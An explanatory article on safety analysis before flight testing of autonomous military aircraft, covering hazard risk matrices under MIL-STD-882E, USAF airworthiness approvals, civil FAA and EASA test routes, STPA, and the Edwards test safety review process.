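# Safety Analysis Before Flight Test: Hazard Analysis, Airworthiness Approval and Developmental Testing of Autonomous Aircraft and Vehicles

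## Why an autonomous system may be tested before its hazards are understood

Safety analysis before flight test identifies how a planned test could hurt someone or destroy an aircraft, early enough to change the test or the aircraft. Test organisations have long done this for piloted aircraft. It is harder for autonomous aircraft, partly because analysts can learn some of what they need to know about the aircraft's behaviour only by flying it. An autonomous aircraft can carry out a task that people have delegated to it without needing continuous control from outside. Its flight autonomy is the software that keeps it flying, and its mission autonomy is the software that determines what it should do.

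The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*, issued in September 2025, gives general guidance for American military systems, mainly to government test teams that work independently of the developer. It collects policy, describes 15 challenges and matches them with methods. It covers integrated military systems that act physically on land, in water, in the air or in space, whether their software learned from data or follows complex hand-written rules. It excludes simple automatic machines, decision aids that do not act physically, and commercial systems with no military purpose. The guidebook is advisory, so a programme may skip any of its methods unless another instruction requires them.

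### Developmental and operational testing

Developmental test and evaluation is testing done while a system is still being designed and changed, to find faults and measure performance before users test it in realistic operations. Engineers might fly a new flight-control program at gradually higher speeds, notice that the aircraft rocks from side to side, rewrite part of the software and fly again. In operational testing, a military crew takes the aircraft on something like a real mission, and evaluators judge whether it does the job. Different Pentagon offices oversee the two kinds of testing. The guidebook came from the research and engineering side, while a manual from the Department of Defense (2024) on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems came from the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation.

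Testing traditionally proceeded in sequence, from early research through the vendor's own tests, developmental testing and operational testing to follow-on tests after the military had accepted the system. The Department of Defense now wants a continuum, in which testing starts with the first experiments and continues after fielding, because the software keeps changing, in some cases weekly or even daily. This complicates safety, because developmental tests have always flown unfinished designs, and under the continuum a design may never be finished in the traditional sense.

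### Hazard, risk and what remains

Suppose a team plans to fly an uncrewed jet slowly with its nose high to learn how it behaves near the stall. The jet might leave controlled flight and spin. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss, so the spin is the hazard and a resulting crash is the loss. Severity is how bad the loss would be. A crash that destroys the jet is more severe than a hard landing that bends its undercarriage. Probability is how likely the loss is, and a spin is more likely during the slow-flight test than during level flight to the range. Risk combines severity and probability, so the test carries more risk than the flight to the range, even though a crash would be equally severe in either.

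American programmes grade the severity and probability of hazards under MIL-STD-882E, the military standard for system safety. AcqNotes, a reference site on defence procurement, dates the standard to 27 September 2023, and the Department of the Air Force (2026) still cited it in safety instructions of 1 May 2026. The standard has four grades of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and five of probability, from improbable to frequent, with a sixth for hazards that designers have eliminated. Each pairing of severity and probability gives a risk level of high, serious, medium or low. A catastrophic outcome rates as high risk if its probability is "occasional", serious if "remote" and medium if "improbable". Its risk falls below medium only if the hazard is eliminated.

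For a new autonomous aircraft, the probability grade is the less reliable of the two. "Remote" means unlikely but possible within the life of an item, and someone has to choose that grade, or a more probable one, for software that may never have flown.

The team in the example could fit a spin-recovery parachute and set a minimum altitude for the test, but the parachute might still fail to open. The risk that remains after such safeguards is called residual risk, and a named official must accept it. Since March 2007, Defense Department policy has required that acceptance before people, equipment or the environment are exposed to the hazard.

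### Three processes before first flight

Airworthiness approval is an authority's finding that an aircraft, in a stated configuration and within stated limits, is safe enough to fly. Engineers support this finding with system safety work, in which they look for hazards in the design, reduce them where they can and document the remaining risk.

Test safety review looks at the test. People independent of the test judge its hazards and safeguards before an official accepts the remaining risk.

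Those reviewers judge a hazard analysis of the test, in which the test team works out what could go wrong on these particular flights. Teams traditionally record it in a worksheet called a test hazard analysis (THA), which lists each hazard specific to the test with its causes, effects and safeguards. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a newer method for finding how commands and feedback among people, software and machines can lead to a loss even when nothing breaks.

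The *412th Test Wing Test Safety Handbook* (Demsher, 2025) gives an example of the usual order. It describes the process at Edwards Air Force Base in California, where the wing tests military aircraft. A simplified version follows.

| Stage | What happens | Process |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Design and build | Engineers analyse the aircraft's hazards; an authority assesses a stated configuration | Airworthiness and system safety |
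| 2. Test planning | The test team writes the test plan; technical reviewers check that it is adequate | Preparation for the safety work |
| 3. Safety planning | The team identifies the test's hazards, chooses safeguards and proposes a level of residual risk | Hazard analysis of the test |
| 4. Safety review | Independent reviewers question the plan, improve it and assess the residual risk | Test safety review |
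| 5. Approval | An official accepts the residual risk or refuses it | Test safety review |
| 6. First flight | The team flies, and amends the plan when it learns something new | All three, if the change affects them |

The stages overlap. Test planning and safety planning inform each other, and airworthiness work may still be going on when the test team starts its own analysis. Demsher recommends obtaining the final airworthiness assessments before the safety review. If they arrive later, particularly if they contain new hazards, the chair of the review board may reconvene the board. The programme manager must also issue a safety release for the system before each developmental or operational test that involves personnel.

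At Edwards, the safety plan covers hazards that the test creates or makes worse. A bird strike is normally an ordinary hazard of flying, so the plan leaves it out unless the test makes one more likely. This works well when a familiar aircraft carries a new sensor pod, because years of service have already shown how the aircraft behaves. A new system has no normal operations to compare with, so Demsher has teams treat the hazards of its initial testing as peculiar to the test. The test team therefore has many hazards to cover on its worksheet before an autonomous aircraft's first flights, even though it may have had no part in the design.

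### What changes when no pilot is in continuous control

The Department of Defense's account of safety starts from the fact that it is much harder to show that no hazards remain than to show that one exists, which takes only a single example. In a piloted aircraft, the pilot is an independent layer of protection who can deal with at least some of the hazards the analysts missed. For example, a test pilot who feels an unexpected shudder can ease off before anyone has worked out the cause. If the aircraft flies itself, someone must have built that response into the software or the remote crew's procedures beforehand.

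In this sense, responsibility shifts from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester. Operators spend years learning to avoid trouble through training and experience, and much of what they learn has never been written down as a software requirement. The department considers moving all of it into a design a massive undertaking. Human operators are also fallible, and accidents in military systems with highly trained operators still kill several people every year and cost millions of dollars. However, test teams knew pilots' failings fairly well.

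A person usually remains involved, often as a remote pilot who can switch the autonomy off. This override protects the aircraft only if the person recognises when to use it and has time to do so. Both are less likely if the person sees the aircraft's state late or only in summary, or does not understand what the software is likely to do next. The Department of Defense counts remote, delayed and non-technical oversight among the conditions that make safety harder to achieve.

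Inspecting the code of learned software may reveal very little about what it will do, because the patterns its model uses depend on the training data as well as the design. The guidebook gives the example of a road vehicle whose vision software was meant to recognise stop signs but learned to stop for a certain shade of red. It would pass any test in which the only red thing was a stop sign.

Testing in small steps, one of the flight tester's best tools, is less effective for a learned controller. Teams normally approach a dangerous condition gradually and compare each result with a prediction before taking the next step. Demsher advises smaller steps where the prediction is missing or doubtful. For an airframe, the prediction rests on aerodynamics, so good results at 300 and 350 knots are fairly good evidence about 325. For a learned controller, there may be no physical model that reliably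 predicts its output, and the same two results are much weaker evidence. Weather, terrain, other traffic and the actions of friends and adversaries also vary, and the Department of Defense estimates that the possible combinations of conditions could easily number in the billions or trillions. No flight programme will sample more than a tiny fraction of them. Simulation can cover many more, but the team then has to determine how closely the simulator resembles the aircraft.

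Separate teams may also design the aircraft and its autonomy. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes such a case. In July 2023, the US Air Force's 40th Flight Test Squadron made the first test flight in which machine-learning agents flew an uncrewed aircraft of the US military's largest class, an XQ-58A. The agents were neural networks trained in simulation by deep reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. They took in the aircraft's state, its safety limits and information about other objects, and sent back commands for roll rate, throttle and the acceleration that pitches the aircraft up or down. The aircraft and the agents came from completely separate programmes, and engineers combined them only afterwards.

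The software and hardware of an autonomous system can each perform well alone and still fail in combination. The software may rest on a wrong assumption about what the hardware can do, or the two may have been built on different assumptions about what a mode label means to the remote pilot. A review of either one alone might not catch such faults, because they lie in how the two fit together. The Department of Defense says that one of the main risks of putting autonomy into a larger system is that subsystems may seem sound separately but prove inconsistent once integrated.

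All of this underlies the statement in section 4.2.5 of the guidebook that testing may often have to take place "before all system safety issues and risks are fully understood". The position is somewhat circular, because the team needs to fly the aircraft to gain the understanding that would let it fly safely. The department adds that this puts new burdens on test safety, which seems right, since the team has to plan for behaviour it cannot foresee. In surveys at a 2022 workshop on testing autonomous systems, participants identified safety as the most critical challenge. This result reflects their concerns and does not show how often such tests go wrong.

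Some questions can only be answered in flight, such as how a controller trained in simulation copes with real turbulence. Others could be answered by a few people reviewing a diagram, such as whether the remote pilot's display shows which controller is flying the aircraft, so the statement is not a general excuse for testing before hazards are understood. The guidebook criticizes habits that leave this second kind of question open, including "fly-fix-fly", in which developers wait for a safety failure and then repair it, and adding safety monitors after initial development when they could have been part of the design from the start. The criticism of late additions also applies to runtime assurance, in which a simpler, trusted monitor watches the autonomous controller and takes over or limits it near a safety boundary.

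The XQ-58A team carried out its STPA after the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes and before the flight test. Bowers and Thomas report that the analysis still found new hazards and gaps. By then the design was fixed, so the team had to cover some of them with what Bowers and Thomas call "band-aids", and they recommend doing the analysis during design. This is one case, reported by people who applied the method and favour it. It still gives anyone planning such a test reason to ask what analysis a team needs once it has the required approvals, and whether that analysis would have been more useful earlier.

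## What an airworthiness approval settles and what it leaves open

The XQ-58A team found new hazards in an aircraft that had already been through the mandatory airworthiness process. This can happen because an approval covers only the configuration, use and environment that the engineers assessed.

The Department of Defense requires an airworthiness assessment for every air system that its components own, lease, operate, use, design or modify. Each service does this under its own rules. The U.S. Air Force's *Airworthiness* (2024), a June 2022 instruction with an April 2024 memorandum attached, defines an air system to include the control station, communications and launch equipment as well as the aircraft. The assessment therefore covers the remote pilot's screens, at least in principle. The Air Force issued a new edition on 30 June 2025, and programmes will need that edition for exact wording.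 AFACPO's summary of the new edition describes the same basic arrangement, in which engineers independently assess a design against criteria and a central technical authority approves it.

### Choosing criteria and gathering evidence

A hypothetical uncrewed jet costs $6 million and flies on a conventional autopilot under a remote pilot's command. Its chief engineer starts with an airworthiness plan, which describes the jet, its intended use, the data that will support the assessment and the approvals the jet will need at each stage. Most programmes need a series of limited approvals for flight testing and a fuller one for service. The Technical Airworthiness Authority, a senior Air Force engineer independent of the programme, approves the plan before the Air Force awards the contract.

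The chief engineer then selects the criteria that apply to the jet, along with the standards and methods for showing that it meets them. This selection, called the certification basis, comes from MIL-HDBK-516, the military handbook of airworthiness criteria. Revision 516C, *Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2014), includes chapters on structures, propulsion, crew systems, avionics, system safety, and computer systems and software. Many of the software criteria apply to an uncrewed jet, but none of the passenger safety criteria do.

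Which revision applies in 2026 depends mostly on the contract. The newest, 516D, came out on 29 May 2026, according to *USAF Publishes MIL-HDBK-516D, Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (lesliehenry1, 2026), a notice from the consultancy Dayton Aerospace. The new revision separates the checks that engineers must finish before flight testing from those that can wait for operations or operational testing, which should make it easier to see what a first flight depends on. Before it was published, Dayton Aerospace expected existing contracts to stay with 516C and new ones to adopt 516D, with no blending of the two (*Preparing for MIL-HDBK-516D*, 2025). An aircraft making its first flights in late 2026 may well be on 516C.

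Next, the chief engineer's compliance report links each criterion to supporting data, such as a wing load test or an analysis of the fuel system, and states whether the design complies. The Technical Airworthiness Authority's specialists then make their own findings. A shortfall indicates a possible hazard, and the programme must eliminate the hazard or have the right official accept its risk before approval. The U.S. Air Force expects shortfalls during developmental testing. For example, if the jet's wing has passed a load test to only 80% of its design load, the engineers can restrict the jet's manoeuvres and let it fly.

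Learned software is harder to fit into this scheme. The U.S. Air Force's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022) warns that such software typically does not meet all the verification expectations in the handbook's software chapter, which suit software with a finite set of states and predictable outcomes. A programme that wants a neural network to support a safety-critical function may need a special architecture and tailored criteria, and the Air Force advises it to consult the airworthiness specialists early. The advisory was still listed as current in Dayton Aerospace's *USAF Airworthiness Certification Library* in early 2026. Britain's Military Aviation Authority (2025) similarly describes architectures in which conventionally developed safety monitors bound the behaviour of the whole system, and it expects significant difficulties in certifying software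 that continues to adapt in use.

Some aircraft get a lighter assessment. If the standard one cannot reasonably be done and the military need is compelling, the U.S. Air Force allows engineers to judge the likely hazards by subsection of the handbook instead of criterion by criterion, using whatever data exist. For eligible small drones, under the Air Force Test Center's *Airworthiness* (2025), engineers may set aside design evidence and look at the manuals, the planned flights, the safety procedures and the flight history of both the type and the individual drone. This makes sense for a drone that has flown thousands of hours without incident, but it is less reassuring if the drone's software has just been replaced, since those hours were flown with the old software.

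### Rating one hazard

Engineers rate a shortfall using the scales in MIL-STD-882E. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that a Pentagon working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard, so a revision F may follow.

*MIL-STD-882E* grades the severity of a mishap by injury, environmental damage and monetary loss. A mishap is catastrophic if it could kill or permanently and totally disable someone, or cost $10 million or more. It is critical if it could cause a permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital, or cost between $1 million and $10 million. Marginal mishaps start at a loss of $100,000 or an injury that causes someone to miss a day of work, and negligible ones fall below that.

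The U.S. Air Force's *Airworthiness Risk Assessment and Acceptance* (2020) assigns rates to the probability terms and a number to each combination of severity and probability. Numbers 1 to 5 are high risk, 6 to 9 serious, 10 to 17 medium and 18 to 20 low.

| Probability per flight hour | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: 1 in 1,000 or more | 1 | 3 | 7 | 13 |
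| Probable: 1 in 10,000 up to 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 16 |
| Occasional: 1 in 100,000 up to 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 6 | 11 | 18 |
| Remote: 1 in 1,000,000 up to 1 in 100,000 | 8 | 10 | 14 | 19 |
| Improbable: below 1 in 1,000,000 | 12 | 15 | 17 | 20 |

Suppose the jet's only generator fails once in 5,000 flight hours, and the backup battery fails to take over one time in ten. The jet then loses all power and crashes once in 50,000 flight hours (1/5,000 × 1/10). That rate is "occasional" and losing a $6 million jet is "critical", so the risk is number 6, serious.

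The crash might also kill someone. If one crash in 100 over the planned test area would be fatal, the rate of fatal crashes is one in 5 million flight hours. That outcome is catastrophic but improbable, so it gets number 12, medium. A hazard with several possible outcomes takes the number of its highest-risk outcome, so this hazard stays at 6.

A better battery that fails only one time in 100 would reduce the rate to one in 500,000 hours. The hazard would become "remote" and the risk would fall to number 10, which is medium. Under *MIL-STD-882E*, designers should first try to eliminate a hazard, then alter the design, then add protective devices, then warnings, and only then rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. For critical and catastrophic hazards, they should avoid relying on that last group alone. A new battery is therefore preferable to a checklist instruction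 for the remote pilot to land quickly when the generator light comes on.

These categories have fixed cutoffs, so the jet's price alone can change the rating. If the same jet cost $12 million, its loss would be catastrophic and the original risk would be number 4, high, even with an equally reliable generator and battery. The rates are also per hour, so they don't directly give the risk over a whole programme. Over 50 flight hours, the original jet has about a one in 1,000 chance of crashing from this cause, for an expected loss of $6,000. The Air Force asks engineers to estimate such projected losses as well as the rating.

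The arithmetic works because generators and batteries fail often enough for engineers to collect failure rates. If the hazard is instead that a learned controller descends too low when its position data freeze, the severity is no harder to grade, but nobody has a rate. If the team flies 50 hours without seeing the fault, and the chance of it is the same in every hour, the team can rule out only rates above about 6 in 100 per hour with 95% confidence. The true rate could still be "frequent". To show by flying alone that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 per hour, the team would need about 300,000 hours without the fault, on one version of the software and in a representative mix of conditions.

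When engineers cannot calculate how often a hazard will occur, the U.S. Air Force lets them choose a probability grade from verbal descriptions and record their reasons. This is reasonable, since the alternative is to leave the hazard unrated. But a grade of "remote" chosen this way means that informed people think the event is unlikely, while the same grade in the next row of the hazard log may be based on thousands of hours of generator data. The official who accepts both risks ought to know which grade is based on judgment and which on data.

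### Accepting the risk and releasing the aircraft

Before an official accepts a serious risk for developmental testing, the programme has to consult the Technical Airworthiness Authority, the Air Force Safety Center and the commander of the test group, among others. For a high risk, it must also consult the commander of the test centre, the commander of Air Force Materiel Command and the Air Force's chief of safety.

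Programmes used to seek several rounds of acceptance from the acquisition chain during testing. The April 2024 memorandum replaced these with a single acceptance, before first flight, of the risks inherent in the design, and left the risks of the test to the test organisation. Engineers would keep assessing the design during the test campaign to "inform, rather than interrupt" it, but a major programme had to report any new high risk immediately. The memorandum was valid for at most a year, but the U.S. Air Force intended to make the changes permanent in its rewrite of the instruction. Testing reveals and reduces design risks, which is a good reason not to stop it at every new finding. However, the arrangement makes the test organisation's own hazard analysis more important, because fewer people outside the organisation will re-examine the risks during testing.

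Once the risks are accepted, the Technical Airworthiness Authority can issue a Military Flight Release. The release is for an aircraft that carries more risk than a mature one should, and it lasts for a limited period, to cover a temporary activity such as a flight test. A mature design that substantially meets its criteria can get a Military Type Certificate instead. Under *AWB-160*, a U.S. Air Force bulletin on approvals, the documents accompanying an approval identify every configuration covered and its intended use. They also include the accepted risks, the operating and maintenance manuals, any further restrictions and, where relevant, the flight test plans.

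For the jet, the release might allow flights below 300 knots over one test range, with a named version of the autopilot, for six months. The programme manager also certifies that the individual aircraft matches the approved configuration and is fit to fly. The authority can withdraw the release if someone discovers a higher risk, and the programme can seek wider limits as results come in.

### The civil routes for test aircraft

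A company testing a civil aircraft in the United States can apply to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for an experimental airworthiness certificate. Under Part 21 of the federal aviation regulations, an applicant doing research and development must state the purpose of the experiment, the estimated time or number of flights, and the area where they will take place, and must provide drawings or photographs of the aircraft. The FAA may inspect the aircraft and ask for anything else it needs to protect the public. It does not require proof that the design meets the standards for a type certificate, and the flights are often meant to help provide that proof.

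The FAA protects the public largely by restricting where and how the aircraft flies. Test flights take place over open water or sparsely populated areas with light air traffic. The aircraft must stay in its assigned area until the operator has shown that it is controllable at all its normal speeds and in all planned manoeuvres, and that it has no hazardous characteristics. It may therefore make its first flight before anyone has shown that it handles well in the air, as long as a crash would probably hurt nobody on the ground.

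In the European Union the equivalent is a permit to fly. The applicant first needs approved flight conditions, which set out the configuration, the test programme, the limits on crew, airspace and operation, and the arrangements for maintaining the aircraft and controlling changes to it. The applicant must also justify the claim that the aircraft can fly safely under those conditions. If the safety of the design is at issue, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves the conditions, or an approved design organisation does if it holds that privilege. A national authority or a suitably approved organisation then issues the permit, for up to 12 months. A change that invalidates the conditions needs a new approval.

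| Route | Before first flight | What can wait |
|---|---|---|
| US Air Force flight release | Independent assessment against selected criteria; acceptance of the remaining risks; limits | Meeting the criteria substantially enough for a type certificate |
| FAA experimental certificate | Purpose, area and description of the aircraft; any inspection the FAA requires; operating limits | Proof that the design meets certification standards; demonstration of safe handling, needed before leaving the assigned area |
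| EASA permit to fly | Approved flight conditions, with a justification that the aircraft can fly safely within them | Full compliance with certification requirements |

The European route requires a more explicit technical case before first flight, while the FAA route relies more on keeping the aircraft away from the public. Many small civil drones use neither route, because they fly under rules that require no airworthiness certificate.

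An FAA certificate is not enough by itself for a U.S. Air Force approval. Air Force engineers also look for differences between what the FAA approved and the aircraft and use that the Air Force intends. When the Air Force Test Center leases an aircraft with an experimental certificate, for instance, its engineers review the FAA's operating limitations and the planned flights. A certificate for flights over an empty desert is little evidence that the aircraft can safely fly in formation with a crewed fighter.

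### How conventional analyses find hazards

Much of the safety evidence behind these approvals comes from three methods. One is functional hazard assessment, in which analysts list what the aircraft must do and ask what would happen if each function stopped, worked badly or operated when it shouldn't. One of the jet's functions is to supply electrical power, and losing all of it means a crash. The severity of the consequence determines how strict the safety requirements for that function should be.

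Failure modes and effects analysis starts with individual parts. For a generator, an analyst lists the ways it can fail, such as a seized bearing or a voltage surge, and traces each one up to its effect on the aircraft. If the analysis also ranks the failures by importance, it is called failure modes, effects and criticality analysis.

A fault tree works in the other direction, starting with an unwanted event, such as total loss of power, and branching down through combinations of causes. An "and" gate means all the causes below it must occur, and an "or" gate means any one of them is enough. The calculation for the generator and battery was a small fault tree with one "and" gate. It multiplied the two figures, which is valid only if the failures are independent. If the heat that ruins the generator also ruins the battery, total loss of power will be much more common than once in 50,000 hours.

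These methods have served aviation well, and anyone testing a new jet should use them, but they are best at finding parts that break. Suppose the jet's software turns it around whenever it comes within two miles of the edge of the test range, and always turns left because that is simplest. A crewed chase aircraft is filming from close by on the left. When the jet reaches the boundary, it turns into the chase aircraft's path, even though every part is working as designed.

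A failure modes analysis of the boundary software would probably consider a missed turn, a late turn and a turn in the middle of the range. It would not normally include a correct turn, because that is not a failure. An analyst could add "jet turns left while chase aircraft is there" to a fault tree, but would have to think of that event first, and would have no failure rate to look up because the software would have worked correctly.

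Pšenička, Fukalová and Lališ (2023) argue in *Implementation of STPA methodology into military jet aircraft certification process* that conventional methods treat safety as a reliability problem and are not sufficient for assessing what people and software contribute. The three, two of whom work for the Czech aircraft maker Aero Vodochody, still call the conventional methods excellent for certification. They accept that STPA alone could not replace those methods, because European military certification requires some numerical results, and they propose adding reliability calculations to STPA for parts that fail at measurable rates.

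### What modern standards add

A safety engineer could fairly reply that this describes only the narrowest form of the old methods. Aviation engineers have known for decades that software fails because of mistakes in its requirements and design, and that a probability of breakage is the wrong way to handle those mistakes. Civil developers instead give each function an assurance level from A to E based on how severe the consequences of an error could be, and level A requires the most rigorous specification, checking and testing. Under the current civil guidelines, SAE International's ARP4754B and ARP4761A of December 2023, developers also check that requirements are correct and complete before checking that the product meets them. The guidelines also call for analysis of how failures spread between systems and which causes of failure those systems share. Pšenička and colleagues compared STPA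 with the 1996 edition of ARP4761, so their criticism does not account for those changes.

*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) also describes a method for software, in which analysts ask what happens if each message or service is missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong in value. The military standard *MIL-STD-882E* requires hazard identification to cover software, interfaces with people, the intended use and the operating environment, and to take account of what users know and can do. It also grades software by how much control it has, and uses those grades to set how thoroughly engineers should analyse and test it.

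The reply is largely right. A competent team following these standards could find the left turn, particularly if somebody mentioned the chase aircraft, so an approval based on this work should not be dismissed as a list of component failures.

An assurance level prescribes how carefully people should work, but careful people can still write the wrong requirement. For machine learning, Fenn and colleagues found no broadly accepted techniques for determining failure rates and no agreed way to demonstrate assurance. They concluded that a learned component with nothing to check it or back it up was unlikely to be acceptable for functions with moderate or higher safety requirements. The scope of the assessment matters as much as the method. Engineers assessing the jet for its intended military use may have no reason to consider a chase aircraft that will be present only during a flight test.

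### What remains for the test team

The test team for an autonomous aircraft should normally assume that the approval leaves at least the following matters open, unless the airworthiness documents show otherwise.

- Handovers between controllers. Engineers may have shown that the autopilot and the autonomy can each fly the aircraft and that the switch between them works. They may not have asked what happens if the remote pilot takes over in a steep bank at low altitude, with the throttle where the autonomy left it, or if two people each think the other has control.

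- Test procedures. The chief engineer gives the test organisation the known hazards and helps it set limits. The order of the test points, the position of the chase aircraft, the words for stopping a test and the people allowed to say them belong to the test plan, which independent reviewers examine separately. A harmless change in the plan can make a correctly working function dangerous, as moving the chase aircraft to the left did.

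- The crew's picture of the software's state. An assessment of the control station can establish that a display shows the right mode. Whether a busy remote pilot notices the change, understands what the software will do next and hears the same thing from the engineer watching another screen depends on the particular crew, their training and the test.

- The pairing of a cleared aircraft with new autonomy. Under the U.S. Air Force's rules, a software change needs a decision, agreed with the Technical Airworthiness Authority, on whether it affects airworthiness. If it does not, no further airworthiness assessment follows. That may be justified if the existing autopilot reliably limits every command from the new software. But the aircraft's original evidence may assume gentle, occasional commands, and a learned agent might reverse its roll command several times a second. Someone has to compare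 the assumptions on both sides, and if the aircraft and the agent come from separate programmes, as they did for the XQ-58A, it may be nobody's job until the test team makes it theirs.

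## How a test safety review turns a test plan into permission to fly

The test team has to use its test package, which contains the test plan, the safety plan and supporting documents, to deal with whatever the airworthiness approval leaves open. Demsher describes the package at Edwards as a contract between the team and the official who accepts the residual risk. That official permits the test only under the conditions in the package, so a team that wants to fly differently has to change the package first.

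The binding rules for this procedure come from a policy of the Air Force Test Center (2022) and a supplement by its 412th Test Wing (2023). The basic method is older. *The Air Force Flight Test Center Test Safety Review Process*, an earlier summary from the Flight Test Safety Committee, also describes teams looking for hazards specific to the test before a board rates the risk.

| Phase | Who acts | Resulting document | What can stop the test |
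|---|---|---|---|
| Test requirements | Test team and technical reviewers | Test plan and a signed technical memorandum | Reviewers find the plan technically inadequate |
| Safety planning | Project safety lead, a test safety officer and a project pilot or engineer | Safety plan with a proposed risk level | A senior leader in the unit will not sign it as ready |
| Independent review | Safety review board | Summary of the review, with a risk rating | Open questions, or too little information to rate the risk |
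| Approval | A commander at the level that matches the risk | Signed approval, sometimes with conditions | The commander refuses |
| Execution | Test team | Approved test cards | A failed go/no-go check, a missing safety measurement or an unexpected event |
| Closure | Test team and the wing's test safety office | Closure record with lessons learned | Closure itself ends permission to test |

### Planning the test and its safety

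The test plan comes first because a test that cannot produce useful data does not justify any risk. Technical reviewers check that the planned flights would meet their objectives and sign a memorandum saying so. Safety reviewers do not reopen this question later, but they ask whether a less risky technique would produce the same data. If the wing is just helping with someone else's test, the memorandum only confirms that the test is a reasonable use of the wing's resources and notes any significant technical risks.

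The project safety lead, who needs test experience and familiarity with the system, then writes the safety plan with the rest of the team. Their sources include the system safety analyses, the contractor's data and the safety plans of similar tests. Old plans save time, but people are tempted to copy them. In *Simplifying the Test Hazard Analysis*, a talk about testing electric aircraft at Honda's research institute, Oxford recommends thinking through each test afresh before consulting earlier worksheets, even if the team flew a similar test a few weeks before. Oxford's team also brings in the designers, including control engineers who know the system so well that they find it hard to explain. Involving designers is useful for autonomous systems, where the people who trained the software may be the only ones who know what it does in unusual conditions.

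The team chooses safeguards in an order of preference similar to the one for aircraft design. It first tries to design the test so that the hazard cannot occur, which may mean abandoning the test. It then considers, in order, changing the test method, adding safety devices, adding warnings and live monitoring, and relying on procedures and training. Changing the method can be easy with autonomous aircraft. For example, a team could first give the software an imaginary boundary in the middle of the range to see whether the aircraft turns back there, and then fly it towards the real boundary.

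The package also lists the measurements that engineers must watch live. Demsher distinguishes safety-of-test parameters, which they monitor during test points, from safety-of-flight parameters, which they monitor for the whole flight. The test generally does not proceed without all of these measurements. Wing load is an obvious candidate on a piloted aircraft, and a team testing an autonomous one should consider including the software's mode. If the remote pilot cannot take over safely without knowing which controller is flying, losing the mode display should stop the test.

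Four people sign the package before it goes to reviewers: the safety lead, the test safety officer, the project pilot or test engineer, and a senior leader of the test unit. Demsher acknowledges that the unit may face schedule pressure but tells safety officers not to sign until the documents are mature.

### Minimizing procedures and hazard worksheets

Most safeguards in the safety plan take one of two forms. A general minimizing procedure is a stand-alone instruction, such as a weather limit, a rule for the chase aircraft or a condition for starting the test. A test hazard analysis is a worksheet that normally covers a single hazard. Demsher suggests a general procedure for a simple or one-off hazard, and a worksheet for a hazard with several causes, many steps or branching decisions. A safeguard that applies to several worksheets may be best written once, as a general procedure.

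The wording of each instruction matters because people will use it in a briefing or under pressure. Demsher wants each instruction to use "shall", name the person who acts and state any condition first. Demsher rules out phrases such as "if able" because they do not reliably require anything. For the uncrewed jet that always turns left at the edge of the range, a general procedure might read: "Within five nautical miles of the range boundary, the chase pilot shall stay to the right of the jet."

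The Air Force Test Center separates two kinds of safeguard on a worksheet. Controls act on the causes of a hazard to make it less likely. Corrective actions are taken after the hazard has occurred to prevent or limit the mishap. A spin-recovery parachute, for instance, is a corrective action because it may prevent a crash but does not prevent the spin.

The following row is a hypothetical example in which the same $6 million jet is flying towards the boundary at 300 knots under new autonomy software, which should turn it back two nautical miles from the edge.

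| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The jet leaves the test range under autonomous control |
| Causes | (1) The jet's position data freeze. (2) Someone has loaded the wrong boundary. (3) The software puts its mission task ahead of the turn. (4) The remote pilot expects the software to turn and waits too long |
| Effects | Collision with other air traffic or a crash outside the range; deaths; loss of the jet |
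| Controls | (1) The control room engineer shall compare the jet's reported position with range radar throughout the flight and call for a takeover if they disagree. (2) Before engine start, two people shall check the loaded boundary against the range chart. (3) The team shall complete turns at an imaginary boundary in mid-range before any flight towards the real one. (4) If the jet is not turning at 1.8 nautical miles, the remote pilot shall take control and turn it back |
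| Corrective actions | The remote pilot shall turn the jet back towards the range. The range safety officer shall warn air traffic control and, if the jet does not respond, end the flight |
| Severity and probability | Catastrophic; remote, by judgment |
| Proposed risk | Medium, for the purposes of the example |
| Comments | The jet has not flown with this software before |

The team rates severity and probability assuming all the safeguards are in place. On the test centre's scale, damage of $2.5 million or more is enough to make a mishap catastrophic, so losing the $6 million jet would be catastrophic even if nobody were hurt. An airworthiness engineer would rate the same loss as critical. Only damage and injury count towards severity. In Demsher's example, a $5 million mission that returns to base without finishing is expensive for the programme but not a catastrophic mishap. Companies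 may want to count other kinds of harm. Oxford includes business reputation and points out that a start-up might not survive the loss of a vehicle.

The probability is harder to defend. Demsher tells reviewers to rely mainly on the verbal definitions, and Oxford also uses no numbers for a vehicle that might fly only 100 hours in total. "Remote" in this row therefore means that the team believes its four controls will work, and the reviewers' main task is to check that belief.

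### What independent reviewers do

An independent reviewer must have no financial, professional or reputational stake in the test's success and must not have been directly responsible for writing the package. Demsher does allow reviewers who gave some help with the safety plan or will take part in the flying. Reviewers may also come from the same unit, though the Air Force Test Center prefers outsiders, particularly for medium- and high-risk tests. The chair must be a government employee who is not controlled by the organisation running the test.

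If a board with members from the test unit rates the risk higher than the team proposed, the chair must consider whether different reviewers should assess the test, presumably because a riskier test calls for more independence. But the rule does not cover the more worrying case, in which colleagues agree with a proposed rating that is too low.

A formal safety review board has at least a chair, a technical reviewer and an operations reviewer with experience of similar tests. The team presents the project, and the board goes through the plan, the procedures and each worksheet. Its members then rate each hazard and the test as a whole. The overall rating cannot be lower than that of the worst hazard, but it can be higher if the test is complex, the team is inexperienced or the board suspects unidentified hazards. Boards reviewing new autonomy should use this freedom, since a short list of worksheets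 may only mean that the team overlooked hazards.

If the members disagree, the chair decides, and the dissenters record their reasons for the approving official. Demsher advises the official not to attend, because a commander's presence could influence the rating. The board cannot dictate what goes into the package, so the team controls its plan, but an unanswered question can keep a test point from being approved. Neither the team nor the approving official sets the final risk rating.

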